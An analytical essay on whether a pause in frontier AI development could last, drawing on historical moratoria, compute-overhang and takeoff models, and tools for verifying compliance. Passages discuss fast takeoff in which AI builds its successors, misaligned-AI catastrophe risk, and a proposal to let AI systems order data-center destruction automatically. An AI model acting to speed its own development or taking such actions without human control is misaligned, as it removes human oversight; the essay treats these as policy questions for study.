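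People's purchases may be better evidence of their concern than what they say. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the number of people with flood insurance in a US community rose by as much as 9 percent after a large flood there, then steadily declined. After nine years he could no longer detect any effect. The decline was faster in places with growing populations, perhaps because newcomers had not experienced the flood. An AI pause would face similar turnover as the officials who negotiated it retired or lost elections.

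### When costs outweigh concern

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the two forces combine. Suppose public concern about AI starts at 100 points when a pause begins. Of these, 30 points last indefinitely and 70 fade with the half-life that L’Her and colleagues measured after Fukushima. The political weight of the forgone benefits starts at 10 points and grows by 10 a year:

concern after t years = 30 + 70 × 2^(−t/0.94)

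weight of forgone benefits after t years = 10 + 10t

If the pause ends once the benefits outweigh the concern, it lasts 2.9 years. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | The pause lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years |
| Twice as much of the concern that fades | 3.3 years |
| Half as much again of the concern that lasts | 3.9 years |
| A new incident after two years restores the faded concern | 3.8 years |
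| Forgone benefits grow half as fast | 4.5 years |

A much greater initial alarm adds only about five months to the pause, because most of it has faded by the third year. Slowing the growth of the forgone benefits adds more than a year and a half. Different numbers could change which has the larger effect, but in any version extra alarm that fades quickly does little to sustain a long pause.

Investors may react strongly to a slowdown. After the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3 percent in a day and those of AMD, another chipmaker, fell 17.3 percent, though Congress had not yet passed any legislation. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) attributes the losses to fears of closer scrutiny of data centers and slower AI development. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its own release later that month, but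 a law that held back the whole industry would threaten far more profit.

Patients would be harder to organize because nobody can know which diseases an unbuilt model would have cured. That would change if a country outside the agreement built the model and started using it in hospitals.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives viruses or other organisms new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Its supporters want to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an accident could start one. In January 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year.

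Concern returned in mid-2014, when US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they weakened confidence in laboratory safety. In October the White House paused federal funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous.

The pause affected about twenty projects. Within months the National Institutes of Health began exempting some of them, including work on mice that could catch MERS. Researchers needed these mice to test treatments. About half of the projects eventually continued. Concern about losing medical benefits had therefore weakened the pause long before it ended.

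The NIH lifted the rest of the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky projects before funding them. The government had said from the start that the pause would last until it had a new policy, so this was a planned ending as well as a reversal. Critics later complained that the reviews were secret.

The pause was easy for the government to end because it only had to change its own funding rules, without a vote in Congress or another country's consent, and the laboratories still had their equipment. The affected scientists had strong reasons to want their grants back, while few voters were following the issue. Covid-19 revived public concern as people argued over whether the virus had come from a laboratory, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

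### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany changed its nuclear plans several times, but each change required legislation. A 2002 law passed by a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens set limits that would have closed the country's reactors by the early 2020s. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of 12 years.

Fukushima reversed that within days. Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline for three months, a suspension that Barnett cites as a warning about temporary measures. In the summer of 2011 parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The change was expensive because the government had only just granted the extra years, and in 2021 it agreed to pay energy companies about 2.4 billion euros in compensation.

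L'Her and colleagues treat Germany's energy strategy as an example of a hasty decision based on immediate public feeling. Public alarm had hastened the nuclear phase-out, but by their measure, online sentiment toward nuclear power had recovered several years before the last reactors closed.

The main test came in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe and energy prices rose sharply. The German government allowed the last three reactors to run until April 15, 2023, only three and a half months past the deadline. Polls at the time showed that most Germans opposed the final shutdown, but it went ahead. The operators had spent a decade preparing to close, and running for several more years would have required new fuel, staff and safety reviews. The governing coalition included the Greens, for whom ending nuclear power had been a founding cause. Closure was also the legal default, since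 a longer extension would have needed a new majority in parliament.

These differences help explain why the German policy was harder to reverse than the American funding pause. Germany had an organized party committed to the policy, a law that closed the reactors unless parliament intervened, and physical changes that made restarting expensive. An AI pause could have all three. But it would probably face more pressure than the German policy did, because Germany could buy electricity from its neighbors and did not fear that a rival would gain decisive military power from its own reactors.

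### Public opinion and government policy on AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The AP-NORC polling center surveyed 2,140 people and found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

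Those figures show broad unease but not how it changes over time. A July 2023 survey reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 72 and 64 percent isn't evidence of falling concern. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. Concern therefore held steady for two years while AI was advancing and making news, but it might not hold steady during a pause, when AI might do less of both.

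Pollsters have also seldom told people what they would give up in a slowdown. In a 2025 survey, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 percent preferred speed despite the risk of mistakes (The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025)). "Slower progress" is a vague and mild description of what people could lose. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would still support a pause in its fifth year if it meant lower pensions, later cancer treatments or a Chinese lead.

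The same is true of stronger measures. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports a 2023 survey in which 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The think tank that commissioned both this survey and the July 2023 one favors a cautious approach to AI. Answers like these show that many voters would welcome a pause, but not how long their support would last.

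Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and his administration has eased federal permitting to speed up data center construction. The Democrats' midterm victory may bring closer oversight, but a law imposing a pause would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress.

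China already regulates AI more extensively than any other country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that its rules, which include mandatory registration and testing of models, have not dramatically slowed innovation. Experience with these rules could help Chinese officials enforce a pause at home. But the rules let companies keep advancing, so they do not show that Beijing would accept a pause.

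### Ways to keep support

Most proposals already include one remedy, leaving existing models in use. Such a pause would take nothing away from users, unlike the German phase-out, which closed working power plants. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy, because people have barely begun to use them fully. New uses for old models could provide years of growth. Eventually, though, those uses would become harder to find, and people would compare what they had with what better models might offer.

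Governments could also share the gains from existing models, for example by taxing the companies that run them and paying every citizen a dividend like the one in *AI 2040*. If the payments continued only while the pause did, voters would lose money when it ended. But AI companies could weaken this incentive by promising a larger dividend from better models.

Groups that earn their living from a pause would have a steadier reason to defend it. They might include inspectors, safety auditors and the owners of chips that run only approved models. Peters and Hogwood point out that once a government program exists, its employees and clients may resist changes that threaten their jobs or benefits. The gain-of-function pause created no sizable group of this kind. However, such groups might also oppose ending a pause after researchers had solved alignment.

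How long a pause lasts also depends on the rule for ending it. Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewed flood insurance, so that people stay covered after their fear has faded. An AI pause could likewise continue until a legislature voted to end it. If it needed a new vote every year, supporters would have to win a majority each time as public concern declined.

This protection depends on who can end the pause. The gain-of-function pause had no expiry date, but officials could end it themselves. In Germany, only parliament could change the closing date. An international pause would be less protected, since one leader might be able to withdraw a country, as Trump did with the Iran deal. But making a restart harder would increase the risk of the permanent pause that Barnett fears.

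### Fresh incidents during a pause

Concern might not fade if AI keeps causing harm. Existing models would keep running during a pause, and criminals could use them to attack hospitals or power grids. Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that if such attacks crippled critical infrastructure, policymakers might quickly change their minds about which options were reasonable.

Research on other dangers supports this to some extent. Gallagher found that flood insurance take-up rose and declined in the same way after each new flood in a community. It also rose, by a third as much, in places that had no flood but shared a television market with one that did. An AI disaster in one country might similarly strengthen support for a pause in others. In Japan, anxiety about terrorism jumped between surveys in 2012 and 2015. Nakayachi and Nagaya attribute the increase to Islamic State's killing of two Japanese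 hostages shortly before the 2015 survey.

Minor incidents would probably do much less than a serious attack to sustain public concern. Half of the small nuclear incidents that L'Her and colleagues identified had no visible effect on online sentiment, and the effects of the others faded within days. But a serious attack could also turn people against the pause. If old models caused the damage, voters might conclude that the pause on new ones had not made the public safer, and companies could argue that defenders needed better AI.

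## What happens when a long pause collapses

Governments can still end a pause in an orderly way after it loses political support, by agreeing on a restart date, returning chips to training in stages and keeping inspectors in place throughout. A pause can also end overnight if one party starts training and the others believe they must follow. Chips, ideas and money accumulate during the pause in either case, but in a sudden collapse nobody controls how fast developers use them.

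### What developers could use at once

Chips are the largest part of the overhang. Under most proposals, companies keep running existing models, so they would keep buying chips to serve customers and could switch much of that hardware to training after a collapse. Lifland and colleagues warn that compute not used for capability work under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff (the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development) once the agreement ends.

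Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this worry to the managed slowdown in *AI 2040*. The plan would multiply the world's compute by about 100 between 2030 and 2033, and by about 100 again by 2040. Its authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's compute might take two weeks. In 2040 it might take less than a day.

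These figures depend on how much faster research goes with more chips. If ten times the compute made research only about three times as fast, as Li Gan assumes, the 2040 explosion would take nearly four days, which is still far too little time to study one model before building the next.

Unused ideas would also speed up AI progress after a collapse. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new methods, but governments could forbid the use of dangerous ones, so a defector could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. Even a simple rule that companies may only serve customers leaves some room for preparation. Lifland and colleagues note that companies might generate training data in advance, and that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Companies would also keep earning money from existing products, and investors who expected a restart would have reason to pay for data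 centers beforehand.

If a long pause collapses, rivals may race because they expect each other to. Carlsmith points out that in a stag hunt each side's best move is to match the other, so news of a single defection could set every patient country racing. Forethought expects the necessary chips and methods to spread during the 2030s, which would allow more countries to join the race. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, compared with 80 and 8 percent before the deal. A leader with so small an advantage would find it harder to slow down again on its own.

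### Belrose's objection

Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely. Most proposals at the time restricted training but let companies keep improving their chips. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause and 256-fold over a twenty-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately.

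Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps. When progress is gradual, researchers can test each system, correct its faults and use it to help align the next one, which is only slightly stronger. After a jump, they would face a system far more capable than any they trusted. She accepts that a gradual restart would help, but doubts governments would manage one, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and pressure to lift it quickly would grow. Even a careful restart would bring better hardware into use faster than if there had been no pause.

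Her argument assumed that AI would otherwise advance gradually, which was easier to believe in 2023 than after Amodei's account of 2026, in which AI already helps build its successors. If takeoff will be fast anyway, there is less gradual progress for a pause to disrupt. Her hardware figure is also modest. At the rate Forethought gives for the early 2030s, building more chips would alone multiply compute 16-fold in less than two years, so the size of the overhang depends more on how many chips governments allow than on each chip's performance.

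### Lost delay and a shorter takeoff

A surge is unlikely to cancel the whole delay. In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and growing compute doubles the speed of research every year. Applying his formula to pauses that begin at the start of takeoff gives these results:

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Delay to the end of takeoff | Share of the pause that the surge cancels |
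|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | – | – |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 56% |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 40% |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months | 28% |
| 10 years | 1 day | 102 months | 15% |

The surge can cancel at most 18 months here, because even an instant takeoff cannot finish before the pause ends. For pauses of any length, the share stays below about 65 percent, less than the 83 percent at which the earlier ten-year example lost its advantage. The last row assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months for a decade, a million-fold increase, so it illustrates a trend more than it predicts an outcome.

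A longer pause postpones superintelligence further, but it also leaves less time to study the systems that come just before it, which is more worrying. The delay still helps if alignment research can succeed with today's models. If useful work can start only when much stronger models exist, the delay may not help, and could even reduce research time when it is needed most.

### When a faster takeoff is safer

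Gan reaches the opposite conclusion from Belrose in one part of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He considers a pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers and nobody does safety research, so any effect on risk must come from waiting and catching up.

A pause doesn't change how many steps developers take to stronger models, so the danger from those steps is the same with or without a pause. Only the danger from having models in use changes. Developers spend extra months with the model they have when they stop, then less time with each later model, because they resume with more compute.

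For a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Waiting with the first model, which is fairly safe, adds 0.028 to the total hazard.
2. Passing more quickly through the later, more dangerous models saves 0.201.
3. The total therefore falls by 0.173, from 1.386 to 1.213.
4. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent, a drop of 4.72 points.

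A pause reduces risk by about the same amount whenever it starts, but a later pause also adds more risk while it lasts because developers are holding a stronger model. The two effects cancel out if the pause starts in month 12.8, and a pause that starts later raises overall risk instead of lowering it.

This requires models to become more dangerous as they become more capable. If every model in use were equally dangerous, the pause would only add months of exposure. Compute also has to keep growing, because otherwise catch-up would not be faster. Gan counts only the danger during takeoff, not any danger that remains once the strongest models exist.

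The result depends mainly on the assumption that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If developers make the same progress in half the time and their monthly danger from advancing doubles, the total danger is unchanged. If the monthly danger quadruples, the total doubles. Belrose's point about feedback is a reason to expect the second case, since researchers with half as long to examine each model may miss much more than they would at normal speed. Gan acknowledges that a faster catch-up could add risk in that case. His restart also involves a single developer, whose pause uses up 12 months of its lead over rivals but delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months.

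Whether a collapse could make a pause worse than none depends on how dangerous the world would have been without one. Suppose a pause is as likely to collapse as to hold:

- If the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent, and a pause that holds cuts it to 15 percent, the pause is worth trying even if a collapse makes catastrophe certain. The average risk is then 57.5 percent.
- If the risk without a pause is 10 percent, a pause does harm once a collapse would raise the risk above 20 percent, even if a pause that holds removes all of it.

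Forethought similarly argues that someone who is 99 percent sure an intelligence explosion would kill everyone has little more to fear from a faster one. But a shortage of compute might otherwise have prevented any explosion, in which case the chips that accumulated during the deal could cause one.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers once paused testing without inspections, and the pause ended in a rush of new tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could detect most nuclear tests. On August 22, President Eisenhower offered to stop American testing for a year from October 31, when treaty talks would open, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made the same offer. Each of the three governments declared that it would stop, but they signed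 no agreement, and nobody had built the stations.

The United States and the Soviet Union hurried to test bombs before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in the last seven weeks. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped as well.

The talks soon stalled over inspections. New American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Relations worsened that May, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and again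 in 1961 during the Berlin crisis.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on September 1, after a halt of almost 34 months, and dozens more over the next two months. One of them, on October 30, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest human-made explosion. A series on this scale takes months to prepare, but the moratorium did not forbid preparation. The United States replied with a small underground test on September 15 and needed until late April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere.

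| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The two countries carried out 244 tests from 1959 to 1962, or 61 a year, though counts differ slightly between catalogs. That is more than the 48 tests in 1957 but far fewer than the 111 in 1958, when a rush to test before the moratorium began inflated the total. The surge regained all the tests that the moratorium had prevented if 1957 counts as a normal year, but only about a tenth of them if 1958 does. The country that had prepared also gained a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing.

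President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would not offer an uninspected moratorium again. The United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on inspections, as Washington wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory and Moscow would accept no more than three. In August 1963 they and Britain settled for a partial ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such explosions from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

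After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground and developing new weapons. France and China did not join, and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The American military supported the treaty on condition that the country stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing, in case the Soviet Union again resumed without warning.

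The nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, but a more durable agreement followed two years later. If an AI pause collapsed, a second agreement might not be possible, because each stronger model may help developers build the next one, which is not true of bomb tests. Two months of sprinting in 1961 gained a country some better warheads, but the same sprint late in an AI takeoff might gain it a decisive lead.

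### The naval treaties and the search for other overhangs

The interwar naval treaties lasted longer and ended more slowly. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleship fleets to fixed ratios, to cap each new battleship at 35,000 tons, and to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936.

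The parties to the naval treaties found ways around the limits. American designers got better performance from the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, and Italy understated the weight of its ships. Navies also improved their carrier aircraft, which the treaties did not restrict.

The Washington treaty required two years' notice to leave, which Japan gave in December 1934. By then it was already planning much larger ships. In November 1937, less than a year after the limits expired, Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, at nearly twice the old maximum weight. A few days earlier, the United States had started building its first battleship since the treaty. The notice period prevented a surprise like that of September 1961, though it did not save the agreement.

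By one set of figures, American naval tonnage then rose from about 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. This is poor evidence of a surge after a pause, because the data are unreliable. A researcher who had looked for overhang in other technologies examined tonnage data going back to 1865 and at first saw signs of it in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in any other great power's. A naval history blogger then persuaded the researcher not to trust the data, which mix warships with auxiliary ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. No available dataset for the period seemed accurate even to within a factor of two.

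The cause of the growth is also doubtful. The United States built so many ships because it was at war, and it would probably have done so without any treaty. Someone who thought the case did show an overhang replied that the treaties had held back ships while aircraft kept improving, so the new carriers of the 1940s were far more effective than earlier ones. This describes well how a partial limit works, but it doesn't show how much the treaty added to the later surge.

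The researcher found overhang to be uncommon elsewhere. Land speed records briefly showed something like it, but few people were working on the problem. This counts against assuming that a technology always returns to its old trend. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI system, unlike a faster car, might help design its successor, and because governments have seldom halted a technology of such strategic importance.

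### Limiting the stock of chips

The most direct way to make a collapse less severe is to limit how much hardware builds up. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap-and-trade system in Plan A that would limit compute growth to one doubling a year. Over five years, this allows a 32-fold increase, compared with about 1,000-fold if compute doubles every six months. On Gan's assumption about research speed, a restart would then be about 6 times as fast as before the pause, instead of 32 times. But the cap can apply only to the plan's later years, because Forethought's figures imply that compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033.

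Forethought would start by banning new data centers and chip factories, which resembles Tom Davidson's proposal to hold back compute rather than software. It argues that governments could easily allow more chips later, but would struggle to make owners destroy chips they already had. This approach has serious disadvantages, because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and better software may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought suggests favoring methods that work only on a very large scale, so that small secret projects gain little from stealing them. It isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

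A cap also gains some time after a collapse, because large computing projects are slow to build. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. But this delay only limits how fast a company can add to its total compute. Within days of a collapse, it could move the chips it already has from serving customers to training, unless they were the inference-only chips of the hardwired pause.

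Plan A relies partly on mutual destruction of data centers to deal with cheating. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it could protect a cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to destroy American data centers knowing that it would lose its own in return. The American project might already have copied its model's weights to safety, in which case the attack wouldn't stop the race.

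Both countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, since either could otherwise rebuild quickly. By then, those could make up most of the physical economy. A government that hesitated for a few days might act too late. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction automatically, which would make the threat more believable but leave nobody to stop the destruction if the alarm were false.

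### Staged restarts and notice periods

Developers can restart slowly even if they have far more compute than before. In Gan's scenario, a developer that stops for a year could repeat its original 18-month path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. It would keep the full 12 months of delay and have more compute left for safety research.

Gan also analyzes a plan in which the developer puts all its compute into safety for the first year and all its spare compute into safety during the restart. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 2 percent at his central estimate of how productive the research is, and to 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which this plan meets his limit on monthly risk. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose about 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the central estimate is right, a version with a shorter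 initial period of safety work, 7.5 months, leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers lose about 4 percent of that value.

A slow restart can still raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's examples, developers are allowed to use only older models for their research, which slows them most when their newest models are most dangerous, but the chance of catastrophe still rises by 16.8 percentage points. A staged restart also needs everyone to keep to the schedule. After a sudden collapse, a developer that limited itself to one-eighth of its compute would expect to lose to one that used all of its compute.

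A notice period could turn a political reversal into a planned restart, but its length has to match the speed of the sprint that follows. The 1963 test ban lets a country leave on three months' notice. That would cover only a small part of an 18-month takeoff, but most of the 3.6 months that Gan's formula gives after a three-year pause. Notice can also help the country that is leaving by giving it time to prepare, as it did for Japan. An AI agreement would therefore need to keep inspectors in place and chip stocks frozen until the notice expired. Even then, a government that wanted surprise would give almost no notice, as the Soviet Union did.

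The last of the naval treaties, signed by Britain, France and the United States in 1936, limited new battleships to 14-inch guns but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan refused the lower limit. Japan refused, and the others could build the larger guns without abandoning the rest of the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise let members raise their compute limit by one agreed step after a violation. This would help against a rival that was slightly ahead and still visible to inspectors, but would do little against one already in a takeoff lasting a few days.

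## Short pauses as a way to build verification and enforcement

A one-year pause could leave governments better able to run a longer one. They would start without a complete list of AI chips, inspectors experienced in checking a rival's data centers, or evidence that the other side would honor a pause. During the year, they could build a chip registry, train inspectors, test procedures, pass a law that sets out what would trigger an extension, and establish a record of compliance.

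*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* puts most of the preparation before any pause. Governments would first build what the paper calls an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They would then plan the long moratorium during a short pause. The AI Frontiers proposal would begin a slowdown sooner, with human inspectors enforcing it while engineers develop better tools.

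### What governments could build in a year

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long it would take to design each tool and put it into use:

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centers to count chips | Could begin at once |
| Registry of chips, their owners and their locations | Under 1 year |
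| Software that recognizes approved work from signs such as power use | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger built-in security, in large numbers | 2 to 5 years |
| Inference-only chips | At least 2 years, plus mass production |

These estimates assume that the major powers would all be as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. A half-hearted pause could easily end before even the registry was finished.

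Counting new chips should be easier than finding old ones. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, speculates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them. He says research on how to check what chips are doing is still at an early stage.

Governments can train inspectors quickly if they have to. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The U.S. government set up an inspection agency the next month, and inspections began on July 1, 1988. But those inspectors counted missiles and launchers, which are much easier to recognize than a forbidden training run.

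The AI Frontiers proposal would make verification easier by giving inspectors far more access. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question employees and examine the hardware. Most AI companies already record much of this information, and inspectors could use AI agents to search it for suspicious activity.

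Access for verification would expose trade secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that spies can already steal most of them, but a government might still refuse to hand them over. Scher and Thiergart also think that more access can often make up for missing technology, so the preparation time a pause needs depends partly on how much secrecy each side will give up.

Other research also supports starting with verification methods that rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and could offer some assurance with little preparation. The other three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and states could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress. Of the eight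 proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven use on-site inspectors but only four use monitoring technology in or beside the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers site visits by inspectors usable now but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Whistleblowers help only if someone involved in the cheating is willing to talk.

A legal trigger is a rule that starts or extends a pause when a stated event occurs, such as a failed safety test. How long it takes to create one depends mainly on politicians. The US government already has some power to stop AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. That suspension cut off access to finished models, but a pause would require power over training.

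A clean record is stronger evidence of compliance when inspectors are more likely to catch cheating. Suppose the United States begins a pause thinking that China is as likely to cheat as to comply. If inspectors had a 30 percent chance of catching a cheater within a year, a year without detected violations should raise American confidence that China is complying from 50 to only 59 percent. With a 90 percent chance, confidence should rise to 91 percent.

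### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose governments agree to a series of one-year pauses. Each has a 95 percent chance of holding, as in the earlier example, and each renewal succeeds with probability q. To reach three full years, three pauses must hold and two renewals must succeed:

chance of reaching three years = 0.95³ × q²

The earlier ten-year pause, with a collapse hazard of 0.30 a year, has a 41 percent chance of lasting three years. The series matches this if q is about 69 percent. The next table compares the single pause with the series over a maximum of ten years. All the probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts, and the calculations ignore leakage and catch-up surges.

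| | Reaches three years | Reaches ten years | Expected time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pauses, q = 50% | 21% | 0.1% | 1.9 years |
| One-year pauses, q = 69% | 41% | 2% | 2.8 years |
| One-year pauses, q = 80% | 55% | 8% | 3.8 years |
| One-year pauses, q = 90% | 69% | 23% | 5.3 years |
| Single ten-year pause | 41% | 5% | 3.2 years |

The chance of each renewal, q, must be higher if a series of short pauses is meant to last longer. It must be 73 percent for the series to be as likely as the ten-year pause to reach year five, and 76 percent for it to be as likely to reach year ten.

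The table keeps q constant, but people who favor starting with a short pause expect it to rise as inspections improve. If the first renewal has a 50 percent chance and every later one has a 95 percent chance, the series still has a 41 percent chance of lasting three years, but its chance of lasting ten rises to 20 percent, four times that of the ten-year pause. If public fear fades, though, q could fall instead. With a 90 percent chance at the first renewal and 53 percent at the second, the series would again have a 41 percent chance of lasting three years, but would be unlikely to last much longer.

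A ten-year agreement would also give inspectors time to improve. If their work halved the agreement's risk of collapse after the first year, it would have a 19 percent chance of lasting the full ten years, almost the same as the series of short pauses with rising odds. Because inspectors would improve under either arrangement, a short pause is the better choice only if it is easier to agree on or much less likely to collapse in its first year.

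The series may end before the slower tools are ready. With q at 69 percent, the series has a 62 percent chance of lasting two years but only an 18 percent chance of lasting five, so secure chips that took five years to introduce would usually arrive after the pauses had ended. Engineers could keep working on the chips after a restart, but governments might by then be less interested in paying for them.

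### Two moratoria in biology

Biologists have twice used short moratoria to work out rules for risky research. The first concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to put such DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes or new antibiotic resistance might escape and infect people.

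In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium in the seven months between the letter and the meeting.

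The Asilomar meeting matched precautions to the danger of each kind of experiment. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Most research could then resume, though the participants agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow. It began relaxing them in 1979 as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than people had feared.

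This was a successful short pause, but it led to a controlled restart instead of a longer halt. It supports the hope that a pause can produce working rules, especially for a managed slowdown like the one Carlsmith favors. It provides little evidence that one year without frontier training would lead to ten years without it.

The 2012 moratorium on H5N1 bird flu experiments was planned for 60 days but lasted 369. The 39 researchers who announced it on January 20 wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss the risks. They kept waiting after the 60 days ended because officials had not finished their work.

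Several rules came out of that year. In March 2012 the US government introduced reviews of research that others could misuse, and in July the World Health Organization issued safety guidance for laboratories working with the modified viruses. American officials also drafted criteria for funding such experiments and published them in February 2013. When researchers ended the moratorium in January 2013, they said work should restart only in countries that had decided on their safety rules, so American laboratories had to wait.

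The new rules did not settle the dispute, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for similar research. Still, the H5N1 case shows that participants can extend a pause past its end date if they agree that the work it was meant to allow is unfinished.

Both moratoria were easier to keep than an AI pause would be. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and their scientists knew one another and depended on public grants and their peers' approval. They also had little money at stake, since Genentech, the first big company based on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. A scientist who cheated might publish first but could not expect to give their country a decisive advantage over others.

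Frontier AI also has few developers, but that does not make restraint easy, because the companies have investors to satisfy and their governments see the technology as a source of military power. An AI pause would therefore need inspections from the start, whereas the biologists could mostly rely on trust.

### Asking for the tools first

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter said the world lacked the means to control the pace of frontier AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

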